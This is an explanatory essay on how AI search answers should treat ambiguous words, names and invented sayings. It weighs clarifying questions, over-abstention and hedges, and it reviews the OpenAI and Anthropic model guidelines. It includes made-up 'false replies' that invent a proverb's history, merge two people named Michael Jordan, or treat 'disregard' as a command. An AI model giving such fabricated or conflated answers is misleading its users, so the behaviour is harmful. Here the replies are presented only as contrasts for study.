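Higher stakes favour asking only if asking is likely enough to lead to the right answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −9, as it might for a question about the dose of a drug. If asking leads to the right answer 85% of the time and the question itself takes off 0.3, asking scores an average of 0.85 − 1.35 − 0.3, or −0.8. A guess that is 70% likely to be right averages −2. Declining is better than either, and linking to a reliable source would be better still.

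A wrong answer can also matter more for some readings of a query than for others. Most people who type "mercury" may want the planet and lose little if they see an answer about the metal, but someone who has just spilled mercury on the floor loses much more if the answer is about the planet. A product may therefore need to mention a rare but urgent reading even when p is above the threshold.

Speed is a reason to ask less often. A person who typed one word to save time may find that answering a question takes more effort than the search did. Clicking a button takes less effort than typing a reply, and an optional question beside an answer takes even less. A product should ask more often when its questions require less effort from the user.

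Deciding also takes time. Baan and colleagues' method requires ten answers and a further step to examine them. If CircleClar starts with three possible answers, it needs 6 lists, 3 rewritten questions and 30 new answers, or 39 responses in all, not counting the work of comparing them. Some of this can run in parallel, but it is a lot of work for every search query. Asking the model for short answers saves time, but Baan and colleagues found that it often removed phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup", which show how the model read the question.

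For common queries, past clicks are a quicker signal. Zamani and colleagues found that people generally used the clarification pane more when earlier users had clicked on many different pages for the same query. A search engine with this data could reserve the slower methods for queries where users want different things. Rare queries have too few past clicks for this to work.

### When caution costs too much

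A product can also ask or decline too often. Both count as over-abstention, and both deprive the user of a good answer the product could have given.

How cautious a search product should be depends on how many queries lack an answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues' training improved results by 17.5 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 3 points on answerable ones. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −2. If the lost right answers all become refusals, the training adds an average of 0.35 per unanswerable query and subtracts 0.03 per answerable one, so it raises the overall score only if more than about 8% of queries are unanswerable. If the lost right answers become wrong ones instead, that threshold rises to about 20%.

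These gains and losses come mainly from mathematics problems and other test questions, so a search product would have its own break-even point. But the made-up sayings of April 2025 must make up far less than 8% of searches. Making a model more reluctant to answer queries in general would therefore lose too much for what it gained, unless many other queries also lacked an answer.

It would also do the most harm to people who look up rare but real expressions, because Jung and Gonen found an overlap between declining those and declining fake ones. A check that applies only to queries about the meaning of a phrase would do less harm. The product could search for the exact words and decline only if it finds no page that uses or defines them. Some real family and regional sayings would still fail this check because nobody has written them down online.

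## How can an unclear query be answered without inventing a meaning?

When a search product finds no page containing "never lend mercury a ladder", it can tell the user so, guess at a meaning, suggest a correction or show only links. An ambiguous word or name needs different replies, because it has several good answers and the hard part is choosing among them.

| Form of reply | Queries it suits | What it costs the user |
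|---|---|---|
| Literal answer, such as a dictionary entry | Single ordinary words | Little, unless they wanted a song or a company with that name |
| Several readings side by side | Words and names with a few common meanings | Time spent reading about the others |
| Labelled guess | New phrases whose words suggest a meaning | They may remember the guess and forget the label |
| Correction | Misspellings and half-remembered sayings | An extra click if the unusual wording was right |
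| Clarifying question | Queries whose readings need very different answers | A click or a typed reply before they get anything |
| Report that nothing was found | Phrases with no record | No explanation, even if the phrase is real |
| Links with no generated answer | Searches for a particular page | Opening and reading the pages |

A product can combine these approaches. It might give the most likely interpretation with an optional question below it, or report that it found no record of a saying and then offer a guess at its meaning.

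### Three queries, answered falsely and accurately

The replies below are made up for comparison. The first query is a bare verb, the second is an ambiguous name, and the third is an invented proverb.

| Query | False reply | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| disregard | "Understood. I've dropped your last request." | "Disregard (verb): to pay no attention to something, or to treat it as unimportant." |
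| michael jordan | "Michael Jordan won six NBA championships and later became a computer scientist at Berkeley." | "Michael Jordan is a former basketball player who won six NBA championships. Michael I. Jordan is a computer scientist known for his work on machine learning." |
| never lend mercury a ladder meaning | "This is an old proverb that warns against helping unreliable people to get ahead." | "A search for this exact phrase found no pages. It could be a warning against helping unreliable people to get ahead, since 'mercurial' means changeable." |

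The first false reply describes dropping a request that nobody made, though the same sentence could be true in the middle of an AI Mode conversation. The definition is safer because it is true whether or not there was an earlier request, but it would not help somebody who wanted to cancel something.

The false reply about Michael Jordan takes true statements about two different men and joins them with "and later became", as if they described one person. A reply about the basketball player alone would be accurate and would probably satisfy most people who type the name.

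The two replies about the proverb contain the same interpretation, and the first is false only because it includes the words "this is an old proverb." Changing it to "This old proverb probably means..." does not fix the error, because "probably" applies only to the meaning and the sentence still implies that the proverb exists. "No such proverb exists" is too strong, since the phrase could be an unrecorded family saying.

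Which reply is accurate also depends on what the product searched for. If it searched only for related phrases, such as "sayings about ladders", then the reply "a search for this exact phrase found no pages" is also made up.

### Covering several readings

Ellinger and colleagues found that language models usually list several meanings when simply asked to define a word. For names and questions, the search product has to select which meanings to include and keep them distinct.

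Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) built a test called *ASQA* from the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. The task is to write a summary that covers the different readings of a question. By their standard, a good summary should let a reader answer each of the more specific questions. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", those include who wrote it and who first recorded it. "Jim Steinman and Bonnie Tyler" contains both names but fails the standard, because the reader can't tell who did what.

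Stelmakh and colleagues also devised an automatic score, which matched people's judgements well. Models from 2022 did considerably worse than people, but they are long out of date.

The standard mainly concerns coverage, which is only part of what a search product needs. A summary that covered ten readings of "mercury" could meet it and still waste most users' time. The standard also assumes that somebody has already listed the readings. Even GPT-5.5 often missed answers or added extra ones when Tang and colleagues asked it for every correct answer.

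Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results distinguish a query's dominant reading, which most users mean, from common readings and minor ones. On that basis, an overview could open with the dominant reading, give each common one a sentence and leave the minor ones to the links, unless they are urgent. When no reading is dominant, it could put the common ones side by side.

### Corrections and questions

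Search engines have long corrected spelling without asking first. Google's ordinary results page may show results for a corrected spelling, with a link back to the words the user typed. The user can therefore see the correction and undo a mistaken one with one click.

For a half-remembered proverb such as "a stitch on time saves nine", the product can likewise give the usual wording and explain what it means. This works less well when no real saying is close to the query, because the model may choose something only loosely related, as Qwen 3 8B did with the made-up Delta Air train crash.

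A clarifying question has a similar weakness. Search Engine Journal describes an informal test with a gibberish question about fishing. AI Overviews and ChatGPT appear to have answered as if the user were combining real fishing tactics. Claude and Gemini treated the question as a mistake by the user and offered possible alternatives. The second approach is better if one of the alternatives is what the user was looking for. Otherwise, the user has to read a list of irrelevant techniques, though at least the reply does not present the gibberish as a real technique.

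That was a single question put to models that have since had several successors, so it is weak evidence of which product is best. But it shows that the same query can lead to either kind of reply.

### Does a hedge change what people believe?

A labelled guess is only useful if people notice the label. The closest evidence comes from *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. Some participants saw answers that expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", while others saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...".

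The first-person wording lowered people's confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with its answers. Their own answers became more accurate, and a further analysis suggested that this was because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes, though they still accepted some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

So a hedge can change what people believe, but it doesn't protect everyone. The result may not carry over to made-up sayings. A medical question has a right answer, and a participant who doubts the system can rely on what they already know, whereas someone who looks up a strange phrase usually has no such knowledge.

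A hedge also has to apply to the doubtful claim. In the overview about Tangermann's name, "presumably" applied to the interpretation, which was reasonable, so readers who took the hedge seriously would still have believed that the phrase was a real quote.

The difference between first-person and impersonal wording is a problem for search pages because they normally avoid "I". But while "It's not clear" only expresses doubt, an impersonal statement such as "a search for this exact phrase found no pages" gives a reason that the user can check by repeating the search. Kim and colleagues did not test such wording, so it could work better or worse than "I'm not sure".

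Google warns on its help page for AI Overviews that AI responses may include mistakes. This general warning applies equally to every sentence of every overview, so it cannot alert a user that "proverb" is the one wrong word.

### "Typo or random keyboard input"

In October 2026, Schwartz published an example of an AI Overview that declined to interpret a random string of letters he had searched for. The overview began, "It looks like your message might have been a typo or random keyboard input", followed by an invitation to explain what he needed. Google also showed the picture of a person fishing that it uses when a search has no results. Schwartz thought he had seen such replies before.

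The reply is mostly good. It offers no meaning for the string, and "might" is the right word because Google cannot know what the user was doing. "Your message" is odd, since the user had typed a search, not a message. The offer of further help adds no information.

More importantly, the quoted text gives no reason for suspecting that the query is a mistake. A part number, a username or a word in another language can all look like random typing. Someone who has copied a part number from the back of a washing machine knows that it isn't a typo. "No pages match this. Check the spelling" would be accurate both for that person and for someone who pressed keys by accident.

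Schwartz objects more broadly, seeing the reply as part of Google's aim of answering every query, however unusual, even when there is no answer. He argues that it is sometimes better to admit not knowing, and that AI rarely does so. This is a strong objection to the invented proverbs but a weaker one to the keyboard reply, which comes close to admitting not knowing.

A short reply may still be better than an empty results page. Users can't tell from an empty page whether their words are misspelled, too new or used by only a few people, and a reply can at least suggest a next step.

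That case is much stronger for readable phrases than for random strings. Google's old "no results" page already did nearly everything the keyboard reply does, and it could not make anything up. For a phrase like "never lend mercury a ladder", a language model can offer an interpretation, which the old page could not, but it can also do harm by calling the phrase a proverb.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

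OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. An early 2025 version already included guidance on unclear requests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists instructions for models to state their assumptions, ask clarifying questions when appropriate and express uncertainty. These were all "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which a model can set aside when the context suggests that the user wants something else.

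In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) linked clarifying questions to risk by telling models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate. Similarly, under the decision rule for search, a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 18 August 2026 the company added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and clarified how its assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A search for the meaning of an invented saying has such a premise.

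The other came on 29 October, when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should work out what people intend rather than simply follow their words literally. Models should also be open about what they do and don't know.

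According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version of the spec has more specific advice on ambiguous questions. The model should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed. OpenAI also warns against following instructions too literally, and against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what somebody "really" wants and acting on that.

One of OpenAI's examples shows a model checking a guess with the user before acting on it. A user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an email about an earlier order mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the good response, the model finds a restaurant and, before ordering, asks whether to add a note about the allergy. In the bad ones, it ignores the allergy or adds the note without asking.

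thezvi finds this example strange, because pad Thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. His wider criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. "Mercury" is difficult in a way that the pad Thai order is not. A wrong guess usually costs little, and there may be no earlier message to help.

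Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules often don't cover every situation. It does not want Claude to be helpful in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". But it also wants Claude to be honest, and it ranks honesty and other ethical concerns above helpfulness when they conflict.

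The version Anthropic released in January 2026 also covered unclear requests. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user really wants, and ask when the ambiguity is genuine. It should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant.

In one of Anthropic's examples of honesty, someone asks what a tarot card means, and Claude can explain the card without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the answer is clearly about the practice of tarot. Accepting the question's assumption does no harm because tarot readers do give the card that meaning. No group of people gives a meaning to the invented saying "never lend mercury a ladder", so a model that assumes the saying has one has nothing to report accurately.

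Neither document shows how models actually behave. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to check whether models follow their guidelines, in which a program writes prompts to test particular ones and a language model judges the responses. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a guideline on being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. The same method could test how models respond to made-up sayings.

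### Why rules for a chat assistant fit a search box badly

Most people who type into a search box are not addressing anyone, so a search product that follows their intent will normally treat a single verb as something to look up. Tom's Guide described "disregard" as a known AI command, but that reading suits a chatbot, because people who write to a chatbot are addressing it.

Chat guidance also relies on context that a search may lack. Chatbot users have often explained their task or can refer to earlier messages, whereas the first search of the day may be a single word. Earlier messages can also mislead. According to thezvi, OpenAI wants models to use context silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising from it. Silent use is pleasant when the model guesses the meaning correctly, but a short label such as "Mercury, the planet" makes a wrong guess easier to see and correct.

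Finally, a search product can show the links and leave out the generated text, whereas a chatbot has to write something in reply to every message. People who write rules for chat assistants have little reason to mention this option, but it may be the best one for an invented saying or for a customer who only wants a company's login page.

The companies with the largest search products have published less on this. Microsoft and Perplexity do not appear to have published guidance as detailed as the Model Spec on how their search answers should treat an unclear query. Google's rater guidelines cover queries with multiple meanings, but they are written for people who judge search results. Google also says it aims not to show overviews for nonsensical searches, but that does not cover what an overview should contain if one appears anyway.
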